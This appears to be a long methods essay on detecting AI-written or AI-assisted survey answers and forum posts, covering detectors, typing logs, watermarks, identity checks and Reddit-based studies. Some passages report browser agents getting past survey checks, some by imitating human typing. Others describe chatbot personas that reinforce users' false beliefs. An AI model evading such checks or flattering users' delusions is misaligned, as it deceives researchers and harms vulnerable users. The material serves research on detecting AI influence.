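Running a second detector is a useful check, but two detectors can make the same mistake. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled human and half AI. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles. They would agree on half by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was (0.882 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.764.

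GPTZero and Pangram disagreed mostly about articles that Pangram had labelled AI. GPTZero agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's human labels but only 78.4% of its AI labels. Russell and colleagues, some of whom work for Pangram, think the two products treat partly AI-written text differently. The test left out articles that Pangram had labelled mixed, so agreement would probably be lower on an ordinary collection of texts.

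Agreement was lower in Karr and colleagues' test, which included many abstracts that AI had edited. Kappa was 0.50 to 0.54, and about 0.2 after the abstracts were run through the humaniser. Counting only texts that both detectors flag reduces false positives but misses more machine-written text, especially text that is partly AI-written.

### Polished answers from the people AI influenced most

Deleting AI-written answers can remove real people whom a chatbot has influenced, as explained in the first section, and detectors often flag text that people wrote and AI polished. Pangram flagged none of Karr and colleagues' original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After a Google model rewrote them to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero flagged 38%. The model was free to do more than correct the grammar, so lighter edits might be flagged less often.

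Suppose a survey includes 500 heavy AI users, all of whom report their own views. A chatbot polished the answers of 100 of them, and 60 of those hold a belief that chatbots encourage. Of the other 400, 40 hold it. The true rate among heavy users is therefore 20%, compared with, say, 10% among light users.

If the detector flags 64% of the polished answers and nothing else, deleting the flagged respondents leaves 436 heavy users, of whom about 62 hold the belief. Their rate of belief falls to 14%, and the gap between heavy and light users shrinks from 10 points to 4, even though the contamination rate was zero. The size of this error in practice depends on whether the people who have AI polish their answers are the ones it has influenced most, which nobody has measured.

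### People who come to write like AI

People who use chatbots a lot might also pick up their style and write that way without help. A detector could then flag an answer that a person wrote alone.

Writing has changed since ChatGPT came out. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that researchers used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words typical of AI had become more common in news writing, while matched comparison words had not. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) started from a list of 14,484 common words and found that slightly over a thousand had shifted in research papers. That is about 7% of everyday vocabulary, though the paper calls the number negligible beside the millions of different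 words in the papers it analyzed.

These studies can't show whether people's own style has changed, because a chatbot may have written the words. Unscripted speech is better evidence. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since extended with data up to April 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed about 825,000 podcast episodes they had screened for spontaneous conversation. To estimate how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT, they combined the trends of words that ChatGPT doesn't favour.

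In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate in the second year after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT most favours, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. The share for "delve" later fell to 15% below the estimate, perhaps because people learned that the word was a sign of AI and began to avoid it. The use of "delve" never rose in sports podcasts.

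*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), a smaller study, gives weaker support. It compared 22 million words of podcast conversation from before and after 2022 and found a moderate overall rise in the use of 20 words typical of AI. Only five of the words rose significantly on their own, and two, "crucial" and "realm", fell significantly. The study leaves open whether AI caused the change.

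Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. Three minutes after the game, people described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change which words people choose, at least for a few minutes.

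There is less evidence that people adopt a chatbot's whole style. In *Mind the Style* (2026), people who had short conversations with a chatbot about a navigation task showed no clear change in message length or overall style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which essays by people who relied heavily on AI differed from those written without it. People who only asked the AI for advice or information still wrote much like those who didn't use it. Both studies were short, so they can't rule out a gradual change over months of daily use.

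Detectors respond to far more than a few words that AI favours, and none of these studies tested whether they flag what heavy AI users write unaided. The closest evidence comes from the more recent abstracts in Karr and colleagues' sample. Pangram flagged 15% of those from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 9%, while neither flagged any from 2013 to 2015. Undisclosed AI use could explain nearly all of that increase, since the PubMed estimate is about the same size. So far, there is much stronger evidence that detectors flag people's writing when AI has polished it than when they have only picked up AI's style.

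But the usual way of measuring false positives could not reveal the second problem. The near-zero false positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero come from texts written before ChatGPT, by people who had never used a chatbot. To find the rate for today's heavy chatbot users, a researcher would have to watch heavy and light users write without AI and compare how often the detector flags each group's writing.

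## Provenance: recording how an answer was produced and by whom

A text detector uses only the finished text, so it may confuse an AI's answer with one from a person who has come to write like AI. A provenance record, which shows who produced an answer and how, can sometimes distinguish the two. Researchers usually have to set it up in advance, because nobody can reconstruct a typing log after the survey closes.

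### Copying, pasting and typing

The easiest record to collect is a log of keystrokes, pastes and switches to another browser tab, made by a short script in the survey page. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, combined a log like this with a text classifier and estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model to summarise a text.

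Xu and Malkin applied the method to an ordinary survey in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. In July and August 2025 they asked 250 people in the US about drones and privacy, 150 of them on Prolific and 100 on Mechanical Turk. A single copy or paste was weak evidence of AI use, because 31% of participants did one or the other at least once. They therefore flagged people who had both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, counting only passages of at least ten words. Some people give a chatbot a screenshot instead of copying the question, so they also flagged anyone who had pasted at least once for every open-ended question. Finally, they flagged anyone who said they had used AI.

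On the same five-minute survey, the researchers flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%). On Mechanical Turk, 39 of the 41 had broken a copy-and-paste rule. With a sample of only 50, the true Prolific rate could be about 2% to 19%. The researchers flagged one of 100 people in two more Prolific groups, which took either a longer survey or one that asked them not to use AI.

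Xu and Malkin did not know who had really used a chatbot. They developed their rules by inspecting these same participants' answers and logs, so the fact that the rules caught everyone they suspected proves little. Two researchers who rated the answers by reading them accepted 11 of the participants the rules had flagged and suspected 6 others. The flagged participants did worse on the comprehension question, but that is a sign of poor data, not of AI use in particular. The rules would also flag someone who pasted ready-made answers into several accounts without using a chatbot.

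A log can also show that most of an answer was not typed, as when a 400-character answer arrives with only 15 keystrokes. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a tool that compares keystrokes with answer length. In three Prolific studies with 928 participants, about 9% submitted answers that they seem not to have typed, despite measures to deter them. In the paper's simulations, this much undetected cheating could shrink an effect by 10% and raise the required sample size by up to 30%. The mixture formula gives similar figures for random answers, at 9% and 21%. Dictation software could leave the same trace as pasting, so a low keystroke count does not prove AI use.

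Unlike the people Xu and Malkin flagged, these participants scored higher than everyone else, by up to 1.5 standard deviations. The tasks differed, and AI help may raise test scores while careless clicking may lower scores on a comprehension check. Researchers therefore can't rely on unusually high or low scores in place of the log.

In a study of belief, an important advantage of typing logs over text detectors is that they can help distinguish answers a chatbot polished from answers it wrote. Someone who wants a chatbot to polish an answer usually writes a draft, copies it, and pastes the new version back. Xu and Malkin's first rule does not flag this person, because they copied their own words and not the survey's. If the log includes the draft, the researcher can also compare it with the chatbot's version. The rule about pasting for every question would still flag someone who polished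 every answer, so the study should record which rule each participant broke.

A person who reads a chatbot's reply on their phone and retypes it as their own answer leaves an ordinary typing log. Xu and Malkin doubt that many people do this, since it saves no time. But it spares them from thinking of an answer, and people may do it more if they know that researchers look for pasting.

The log also collects things that participants may not expect to share, such as sentences they deleted or a password they pasted by mistake. Xu and Malkin disclosed in the consent form that they would record what participants typed and where they clicked. That is the right practice, though it may have discouraged some people from using AI. A script that records only the number of keystrokes and the length of each paste is less intrusive, but it can't recover a draft or show where pasted text came from.

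### Timing, clicks and tab switches

Removing people who finish suspiciously fast, as survey researchers have long done, does not work against chatbots. The participants Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Mouse clicks did not distinguish the groups either, since flagged participants averaged 72 and the others 69.

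Flagged participants switched tabs more often. A rule based on frequent switching agreed with the other rules for 79.9% of participants. But the other rules left 77% of participants unflagged, so a rule that flagged nobody would have done almost as well. People leave a survey page for many reasons, and the tab rule flagged many participants the other rules had cleared and missed many they had flagged.

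### Asking people not to use AI, and blocking pasting

Researchers can try to prevent AI use as well as record it. The best experiment on this is in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), which both sides cited in the argument over Westwood's warning. The researchers paid 720 people on Prolific to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words and randomly assigned them to nine versions of the task. Some participants got no request about AI, some were asked to use their own words, and some were asked directly not to use AI. Some saw the abstract as an image, so they could not copy its text, and some could not copy or paste at all. The researchers then used a text classifier to estimate how many summaries came from AI.

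| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with an obstacle cut the estimate by just over 40%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the table can't show which obstacle works better. The indirect request alone had no clear effect.

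Self-reports did not reliably show who had used AI. Veselovsky and colleagues also had stricter evidence of AI use for 31 people, who had finished impossibly fast or pasted in parts of the ChatGPT page with their answers. Only 11 of the 31 admitted using AI.

Among summaries that the classifier labeled human-written, those written after a direct request kept about 6% fewer of the abstract's key terms. The experiment dates from July 2023 and used a tedious task that suits a chatbot well. Chatbots now read images easily, so showing text as an image is probably a weaker obstacle than it was. It also shuts out people who use screen readers.

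Xu and Malkin blocked pasting for 51 participants on Mechanical Turk, with poor results. About 29% gave useless answers to open-ended questions, such as "yes", or "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Keystroke data were missing from 14% of responses, probably because those participants had disabled or altered the script. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI. Asked to choose a dinner guest, one participant gave a 72-word answer about the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace.

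Blocking pasting also destroys evidence, because it pushes determined users towards retyping, which leaves no trace. Researchers who allow pasting and log it can see who pasted. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing it, which seems right for most surveys. Asking participants directly not to use AI takes almost no effort. On Prolific, the number of people flagged fell from 4 of 50 to none of 50 after a request and a promise not to use AI, though a difference this small could be due to chance. In an experiment, every group should see the request before the treatment, because it reveals to participants that the researcher is thinking about AI.

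### Traces left by browser agents

Pasting rules work on people because they paste text, but browser agents enter it in several ways. Xu and Malkin tested three commercial agents in February 2026, with 90 runs each. Google's Gemini agent declined the survey every time. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, so the ordinary rules detected it, and it got stuck in all 30 runs that blocked pasting.

Anthropic's Claude agent filled in the text boxes without keystrokes or pastes, and completed 18 of the 30 surveys that blocked pasting. But text that appears without keystrokes or a paste is a warning sign, provided the script was still recording other events such as mouse movements. When asked for human answers only, the Claude agent declined all 30 times. Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30, and each time chose the answer that it could not guarantee it would not use AI.

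In *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's early agent Operator take a survey 100 times. Operator pasted its text even when they told it to type. Every session came from a narrow range of data-centre network addresses, with nearly identical device settings. Operator also gave inconsistent answers when it had no assigned profile. Its stated age matched its year of birth in only 28% of those runs, compared with all of the runs in which it had an invented profile.

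Martherus and colleagues had no human participants, so they could not estimate how often these signs would wrongly flag a person. People who hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN) can also appear to be in a data centre. The network address identified Operator, but an agent that runs inside the respondent's own browser uses that person's home connection and computer, so its address would look normal.

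An agent's behaviour may be more revealing than its device. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared seven browsing agents with human users and found that typing, scrolling and mouse movement separated them reliably, while browser settings did so poorly. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) also found that mouse movement was enough to recognise agents. However, its human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and people may move the mouse differently when answering survey questions.

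These results do not conflict with Xu and Malkin's finding about clicks, because they counted clicks by people, most of whom had presumably used a chatbot in another tab and then clicked for themselves. Movement can identify software that operates the page, but not a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer. It also might not catch an agent like Westwood's, which imitates human mouse movements and types one letter at a time.

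### One person with many accounts

Survey software usually records each participant's IP address, which is the network address of their device. Among Xu and Malkin's participants on Mechanical Turk, 41% had an IP address that matched another participant's in all but the last of its four numbers, which often means the two were on the same network, compared with none on Prolific. Prolific participants flagged by the keystroke tool were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant.

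Wang, Jui and Thorpe (2025), in *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?*, found stronger evidence by accident. In one of two password studies they ran on Mechanical Turk in 2022, groups of accounts had chosen the same unusual password. The researchers traced about a third of the 558 accounts to 31 apparent operators, one of whom had 57 accounts.

In the other study, each participant received a random four-digit PIN, which the page saved in the browser. If someone came back with a new account and landed in the same experimental group, the page showed the old PIN. More than half of the roughly 700 accounts shared a PIN with another account in their group. Among that many independent people, only about six pairs would match by chance, so most of the matches must have come from shared browsers. In the password study, the operators' mouse and keyboard activity looked human, and they could pass attention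 checks.

Duplicate accounts do more harm to an experiment than repeating one person's opinion, because somebody with ten accounts will probably land in both the treatment group and the control group and see both versions of the survey. Mummolo and Peterson didn't worry much about demand effects because a participant sees only one version, which wouldn't be true of this person. Duplicate accounts also make the sample look larger than it is, so the margin of error comes out too small.

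A shared IP address is weak evidence against any one person. Students on a campus and colleagues in an office share addresses, and a fraudster can use a VPN to get new ones. Addresses are also personal data that a researcher could leak. A random code saved in the browser, like the PIN, links accounts more precisely and reveals less about the person, but clearing the browser's data removes it.

### Checking who the respondent is

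Panels can link an account to a person in several ways, the easiest of which is to track the account's behavior over time. Rothschild and colleagues list this among the safeguards a survey agent would have to get past.

An account history helps only if the same person keeps the account. The Association for Psychological Science reports that Leib Litman found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker numbers on Facebook, and Wang, Jui and Thorpe found accounts with thousands of completed tasks for sale or rent. They also cite a study in which only 12% of responses were usable when workers needed 50 past tasks and a 95% approval rate. Requiring 1,000 tasks and a 98% approval rate increased that to 31%. Researchers can instead build their own short history of each participant. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* suggests running a small study first and inviting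 people to the main one based on how they did.

A phone check makes extra accounts more expensive. The survey company Verasight requires an American mobile number from a paid carrier and refuses internet phone numbers, according to its *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025). Verasight also compares respondents' details with public records such as the voter file, checks that they take surveys from the place where they registered, and limits how many surveys they can take. Someone running fifty agents there would need fifty phone numbers and plausible identities, and would earn little from each agent.

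Verasight, which sells this panel, gives no error rates for the checks. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, the panel's responses failed AI tests more often than in-person responses did. Much of that gap could come from real panel members pasting their answers, which no phone check would stop. Using public records can also increase error, as matching respondents to the voter file did in Mercer's survey.

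Document checks are stricter. The person photographs a passport or driving licence and then their own face, and software compares the two. This makes it hard to invent people, and repeating the face check makes it harder to use a bought account. It also excludes anyone without suitable documents, and probably many who don't want to give a survey company a copy of their passport. People who distrust technology companies may be among the first to refuse, which could bias a study of attitudes to AI.

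Recruiting a probability panel by post keeps out invented people, because an operator would need fifty invitations to add fifty accounts. An invitation doesn't prove who in the household replied, and most people who receive one never join. Postal recruitment is slow and expensive, but it is the only one of these checks that also corrects how the sample is chosen.

### Why a verified person can still use AI

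All of these checks establish something about an account, usually on the day it was opened, before the survey is taken. The store manager in *Who Answered This Survey?*, who tells his browser's agent to finish the questionnaire, could have a genuine passport, a ten-year-old phone number and an invitation that arrived by post. His agent would start from a logged-in account on his home computer.

Repeating the face check at the start of each survey proves only that the participant was there at the start. To verify who produced the answers, a person or program has to monitor the participant throughout the survey. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort, and propose that platforms offer the locked-down browsers that universities use for online exams, which block other programs. Both would stop most agents and most pasting on that computer, but not a person asking a chatbot on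 their phone. Screen recording may also capture private messages, and some people will drop out rather than agree to it.

It is harder to use a chatbot in a live video interview, because the interviewer hears the answer immediately and can ask what the person meant. Someone could still read from another window, and software can now fake a face and voice on a video call. Both are much harder in person. But interviewers sometimes invent answers themselves, and Sepulvado (2025), a methodologist at the research organisation NORC, lists falsification as a threat in phone and face-to-face surveys as well as online.

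Respondents also tend to report fewer embarrassing things to an interviewer than on a private form, and someone who believes a chatbot has chosen them for a mission may not say so to a stranger. Researchers can avoid most of this underreporting by having people put away their phones and fill in the questionnaire on their own in a supervised room. This is expensive for a sample of 2,000, but practical for a few dozen people, whose answers can serve as a comparison known to be human.

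### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that an AI company puts into its model's choice of words. Stan (2026) explains in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that a secret key splits the reasonable next words into two groups, and the system nudges the model towards one of them. The split depends on the key and the words just before, so it changes from word to word and a reader notices nothing. A detector with the key can recompute every split and count how often the text uses the favoured group.

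If the key splits the options evenly, about 100 of every 200 words written by a person will be in the favoured group, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7. Fewer than 1% of human texts would reach 117, so the detector can use that as its threshold. If the watermark raises the model's share of favoured words to 61%, its texts average 122 favoured words, and the detector flags about 79% of them.

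Suppose someone then replaces a quarter of the words at random. If each split depends on the two words before it, the pattern survives only where three words in a row are unchanged, which is about 42% of the text (0.75³). The average count falls to about 109, and the detector flags only about 15% of the edited texts. Watermarks are also hard to detect in short texts. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected AI users' answers to one open-ended question had a median length of 31 words. At that length, the detector would catch the same watermark about 9% of the time.

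Real watermarks are more complicated, but OpenAI's behaves much like this one. According to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, it catches about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) at a target false positive rate of 1%. That falls to 17% after a quarter of the words change. A watermark survives copying and pasting, and it also survives word-for-word retyping, though retyping would defeat a typing log. A thorough rewrite or a translation removes it.

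Companies have only recently begun watermarking plain text widely, mainly because of the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the Act requires providers to mark AI output, including text, so that software can recognise it. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on sale had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

Anthropic watermarks text worldwide from models launched since August. Information Age reports that Anthropic uses a version of SynthID, a Google system that already marks most of Google's own AI text. OpenAI announced in October that it would watermark ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks and let business customers elsewhere switch the watermark on. A study that compares European and American respondents could therefore find more AI use in Europe simply because more of the text there is watermarked.

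Detectors are less widely available than watermarks. OpenAI is giving researchers access first, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Anthropic had not released a detector by mid-August, though Android Authority reports that it promised one "soon". Google's public checker accepts images, video and audio, but Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* does not list text. Each detector recognises only watermarks made with its own key. If half of the AI-written answers in a survey come from ChatGPT and OpenAI's detector catches 80% of those, it finds 40% of all the AI-written answers, assuming they are long and unedited. People can also run freely available models on their own computers without a watermark.

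A watermark solves the problem raised at the end of the last section. Heavy chatbot users who have picked up AI's favourite phrases don't have the key, so what they write alone will match the watermark's pattern only by chance. The same should hold for people writing in a second language. A detected watermark is therefore much better evidence of AI involvement than a high score from a text detector, although a watermark test with a 1% false positive rate will still flag about ten of every thousand people who write without AI.

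But the watermark can't show what the AI did. Stan notes that text carries Claude's mark even if the person asked only for proofreading or translation. In proofread text, only the corrections carry the pattern, so a light edit may be undetectable, while a heavy one looks like a fully generated answer. A researcher would need the conversation to find out what the chatbot contributed, and some participants are willing to donate theirs.

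Watermarks are nevertheless the most promising of these records for forum research, because the pattern is part of the text and is still there when a researcher downloads a post years later. They cannot identify machine-written posts from before companies began marking text, and a missing watermark is never evidence that a person wrote something.

### Signed content records

A signed record is attached to a file and identifies which program made the file and when. The program calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a private digital key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether the file has changed since. The main standard is C2PA, which OpenAI uses for images. Anthropic adds C2PA records to files that Claude generates, as United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* describes.

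A C2PA signature provides far more certainty than a watermark, since nobody can forge it without the private key. But the signed record is attached to the file, so it is lost when someone copies a paragraph from a document into a survey box or a forum. This makes C2PA useless for plain text as of 2026.

A survey platform could sign its own typing logs in the same way. The signature would prove that nobody had altered the log afterwards, which might help when a researcher's results are in dispute. It would not show whether the participant had typed their own thoughts or copied text from a phone.

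### Proof-of-personhood credentials

A proof-of-personhood credential is meant to show that an account belongs to a real person without revealing which one. An issuer checks once that an applicant is a real person who has not applied before, for example by examining documents or scanning their eyes, and gives them a secret digital key. A website can then ask visitors to prove that they hold such a key, which cryptography lets them do without revealing the key or their name. Each website sees a different code for the same person, so two websites can't use the codes to link their records. Because a person's code stays the same on any one website, that website can refuse them a second account.

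World ID, which relies on iris scans, is a working example. A credential like this would have seriously hindered the 31 people who had up to 57 accounts each on Mechanical Turk. Respondents who trust the issuer would also give up less privacy than by sending a passport to every panel, but those who don't trust it would be missing from the sample.

The credential certifies the account holder and is not tied to the text. People can rent it out, as they now rent out accounts, or let an agent use it. An answer copied to another website has no credential attached. For a study of belief, the credential limits each person to one account, as a good document check does.

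### What each method can exclude

The table lists the methods from weakest to strongest, with stronger methods able to exclude lighter AI involvement. The lightest involvement is answers polished by AI, and the heaviest is AI agents with their own panel accounts. Most studies of belief don't need to exclude polished answers, so a typing log on a panel that checks identity will often be enough.

| Method | Can exclude | Still lets through | Main cost |
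|---|---|---|---|
| Signed content records | Nothing in plain text | Every grade | None for respondents |
| Watermarks | No grade reliably; can flag long, little-edited text from some models | Short or rewritten answers; models with no watermark | Also flags polished answers |
| Account history and phone checks | Many agents with their own accounts | Bought accounts; real people who use AI | Some personal data |
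| Document checks, postal recruitment, personhood credentials | Nearly all agents with their own accounts | Real people who paste answers or send an agent | Sensitive data, or slow recruitment; people who refuse |
| Log of pasting and typing | Most pasted answers and common browser agents | Retyped answers; agents built to imitate typing | Records behaviour, and sometimes drafts |
| Screen recording or locked-down browser | Pasted answers and agents on that computer | Answers from a phone | Intrusive; people drop out |
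| Live video interview | Agents and most pasted or polished answers | Answers read from another screen; faked video | Expensive; people may hide embarrassing beliefs |
| Supervised session in person | Every grade, including polished answers | Dishonest or careless human answers | Most expensive; small samples |

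## Using forum posts and testimonials as evidence

Researchers can't add a typing log or an identity check to an already published post. A recent post may carry a watermark, but for most forum evidence the best available record is the account's other posts and comments. On Reddit these can go back years, so a researcher can compare what a person wrote before and after they became interested in a chatbot.

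### Adele Lopez's search of Reddit accounts

Adele Lopez used account histories in this way in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay posted on the discussion site LessWrong in September 2025. People were reporting cases of "LLM-induced psychosis", in which chatbot users developed delusions, and she wanted to know what these users and their chatbots were doing. She looked through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and recorded cases by hand rather than with AI, in case a model distorted the results. In the comments, she wrote that she had recorded 115 cases and seen many more.

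A typical case starts in April 2025 with an ordinary account, sometimes a long-dormant one. The owner takes an interest in ChatGPT and later reports having "awakened" it, meaning that it now writes as a character with a name and a claimed inner life. Around May, the owner introduces this persona in several forums about AI sentience, with a few lines of their own followed by a long manifesto from the chatbot. The owner's earlier interests then fade, and nearly everything the account posts is about the AI or mostly written by it. By July, some owners no longer write or even sign the messages.

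The texts are strikingly alike, with frequent mentions of spirals, recursion and consciousness, so Lopez calls the characters "Spiral Personas". Many users also share "seeds", short prompts meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and they worked about half the time.

Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. Most cases began with OpenAI's GPT-4o model. She suspects that an update on 27 March caused the rise, because the two updates that people usually blame came after it had started. Posting declined in August, when OpenAI briefly retired the model. She infers that most of these relationships are parasitic, mainly because the persona reinforces the user's false beliefs. But she regards psychosis as the exception and describes many cases as fairly harmless.

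### What an account's history adds

An AI-written post about a change of belief may describe an experience nobody had, a real change that AI put into words, or a belief that AI supplied. A single post rarely contains enough information to tell which.

An account's history is most useful for ruling out invented people. Anyone can generate an awakening story in seconds, but they can't backdate five years of comments about woodworking. The history is weaker evidence if somebody could have bought the account. When a long-dormant account suddenly posts all day about one subject, its owner's beliefs may have changed, or someone else may have bought it. New accounts have no history, and Lopez roughly estimates that 30% of the accounts she saw were new. If that share applies to her 115 cases, about 35 have no earlier writing, which leaves about 80 for a before-and-after comparison.

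Earlier posts can also help show where an idea came from. If someone who has never mentioned machine consciousness starts posting the same ideas that hundreds of other people's chatbots are producing, the chatbot probably supplied them. If the person had been writing about mysticism for years, the chatbot may only have put an existing view into new words. Similarly, one commenter thought chatbots had reinforced users' inflated sense of their own importance rather than created it. Lopez judges that most users had not previously been the kind of people who start such projects, but she gives no count.

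None of this shows that the account's owner believes what the AI wrote. They may be curious, playing along, or trying to help what they think might be a sentient being. Lopez's strongest evidence is for a change in behaviour, in which people let AI text replace their own writing. The AI-written posts are the evidence of that behaviour, so a researcher who deleted them as contamination could not study it.

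The few lines that a person adds to such a post may be its most useful part as evidence of their beliefs. Lopez notes that people who share these manifestos often include a disclaimer about how little they know of the subject. A researcher who analysed only the manifesto would greatly overestimate their certainty.

### What the accounts leave unknown

The longest objection in the comments was that the essay describes the texts in detail but hardly mentions what the users believe. The commenter compared this to explaining Christianity by analysing the style of the Bible, without mentioning that Christians think it is true. Another reader replied that researchers can study how the texts spread without examining beliefs. That may be enough to study how ideas spread, but not to study whether AI changes what people think.

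Lopez answered that she had not wanted to psychoanalyse strangers or expose them to hostility. Her impression was that most of them took the ideas at least somewhat seriously and felt hopeful and important because of them. She based this on their posts, many of which an AI had written. Another commenter asked for interviews in which the researcher could be sure of talking to the human. The essay included none, and Lopez agreed elsewhere in the discussion that they would be very helpful.

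One exchange in the comments suggests that interviews could bring out information that people leave out of their posts. In another unverified account, a commenter described having been in such a state from April to late June, with boundless energy and a physics theory that they now considered basically impossible. At first they insisted that psychiatry had no name for it. After another reader pointed out that the symptoms matched mania, the commenter partly agreed and remembered buying things impulsively, which they had not mentioned at first.

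It is also unclear how many people are affected. Lopez guesses between 2,000 and tens of thousands. She puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, so 20,000 cases would be about one user in 9,500. A commenter pointed out that most people post little or nothing online. If that is equally true of people with these personas, more than a million could be affected, or about one in 190. If the personas persuade nearly everyone to post, the lower estimate is about right. More searching on Reddit can't settle this, because it won't find people who never post.

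The essay came out about a month after the posting had begun to decline. Lopez could see that some people were returning to their old subjects, but not whether they would keep posting about them. People can also stop posting about a belief without giving it up. A researcher could now check the same accounts again, more than a year later, although some owners will have deleted theirs.

Lopez names heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors of who was affected. She had no comparison group, so these traits may be just as common among unaffected people who post in the same forums. She also chose accounts that seemed to fit the pattern, so they look more alike than a random sample of accounts would.

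The similar wording is weaker evidence than it looks. Many personas use the word "ache" for having no memory from one chat to the next, and Lopez suggests that this could be a sign of sentience if they chose the word independently. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) praises her cataloguing but argues that they probably didn't, because models learn from largely the same text, users pass prompts to each other, and newer models may have learned from these posts. The same objection applies to people's beliefs. If a hundred people post the same unusual idea, they may all have got it from one model and a few shared prompts, so a researcher can't count them as a hundred independent cases.

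### Posts about AI partners, labelled by AI

Academic studies of forums have usually analysed far more text than one person could read closely. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,506 posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community of more than 27,000 members for people in relationships with AI companions. It used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to label each post on 19 topics, such as the writer's mood and any benefits or harms. The model classed 25.4% of the posts as reporting a clear net benefit and 3.0% as reporting clear net harm. It found reduced loneliness in 12.2% of posts and emotional dependency in 9.5%.

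These are percentages of posts, not people, and about 69% of the posts did not address the overall effect on the writer's life. The Reddit data includes only top-ranked posts, the ones a supportive community liked most. Anyone who had a bad experience and left is probably missing. The researchers acknowledge selection bias, but some of their claims go further than the labels support. For example, their overview describes 72.1% of users as single, but that category also includes every post that doesn't mention a partner.

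The methods section doesn't describe any test for machine-written posts. The forum requires posts to be at least 95% human-written, except in designated threads. The rule probably helps, but nobody measured how well members follow it. About 16% of the posts belonged to a group in which members introduced their AI partners, and one member quoted in the paper wrote "I'll just let him introduce himself". The sample also included moderators' invitations to weekly threads, which don't report anyone's experience.

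Language models may therefore have written some of the posts that Claude labelled. To check the labels, Pataranutaporn and colleagues repeated the task with a second model, GPT-5-nano. On questions that allowed several labels, the two models agreed on only about half of the labels that either one applied. On single-choice questions, their answers had an average correlation of 0.52. Human researchers reviewed the themes that Claude identified, but the methods section has no mention of comparing its labels for individual posts with a human reader's.

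Two models could agree perfectly and still be wrong, because both might misread AI-written text in the same way. Human readers have rated people as more extreme and more confident when AI wrote up their opinions, and a labelling model might do the same with a post that an AI companion helped write.

This could create a false trend. Suppose 20% of a forum's posts describe a benefit every year, and the labelling model is right about human-written posts but finds a benefit in 60% of AI-written ones. If AI-written posts grow from 0% to 13% of the total, the share Pangram found among longer Reddit posts in 2026, the measured rate rises from 20% to 25.2%. To detect this, a researcher can have people label a random sample of posts and check whether the model makes more mistakes on those that a text detector flags as AI-written.

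### Replika users before and after

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring an effect because it has a baseline and comparison groups. The researchers studied users of Replika, a companion app, who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" on its main Reddit forum. They collected everything each person posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after that person's first post in a Replika forum.

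The researchers compared these Replika users with people who posted in forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about neither. To make the comparison fair, they grouped people whose earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress were similar. This left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group. They then measured how much more the Replika users' language had changed than the other groups' language.

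The share of posts with signs of loneliness rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points more among Replika users, depending on the comparison group. For signs of suicidal thoughts, the extra rise was 0.6 to 1.4 points. The researchers labelled these posts without a language model, using word lists and simpler classifiers that look for short phrases and were trained on posts from forums such as r/SuicideWatch.

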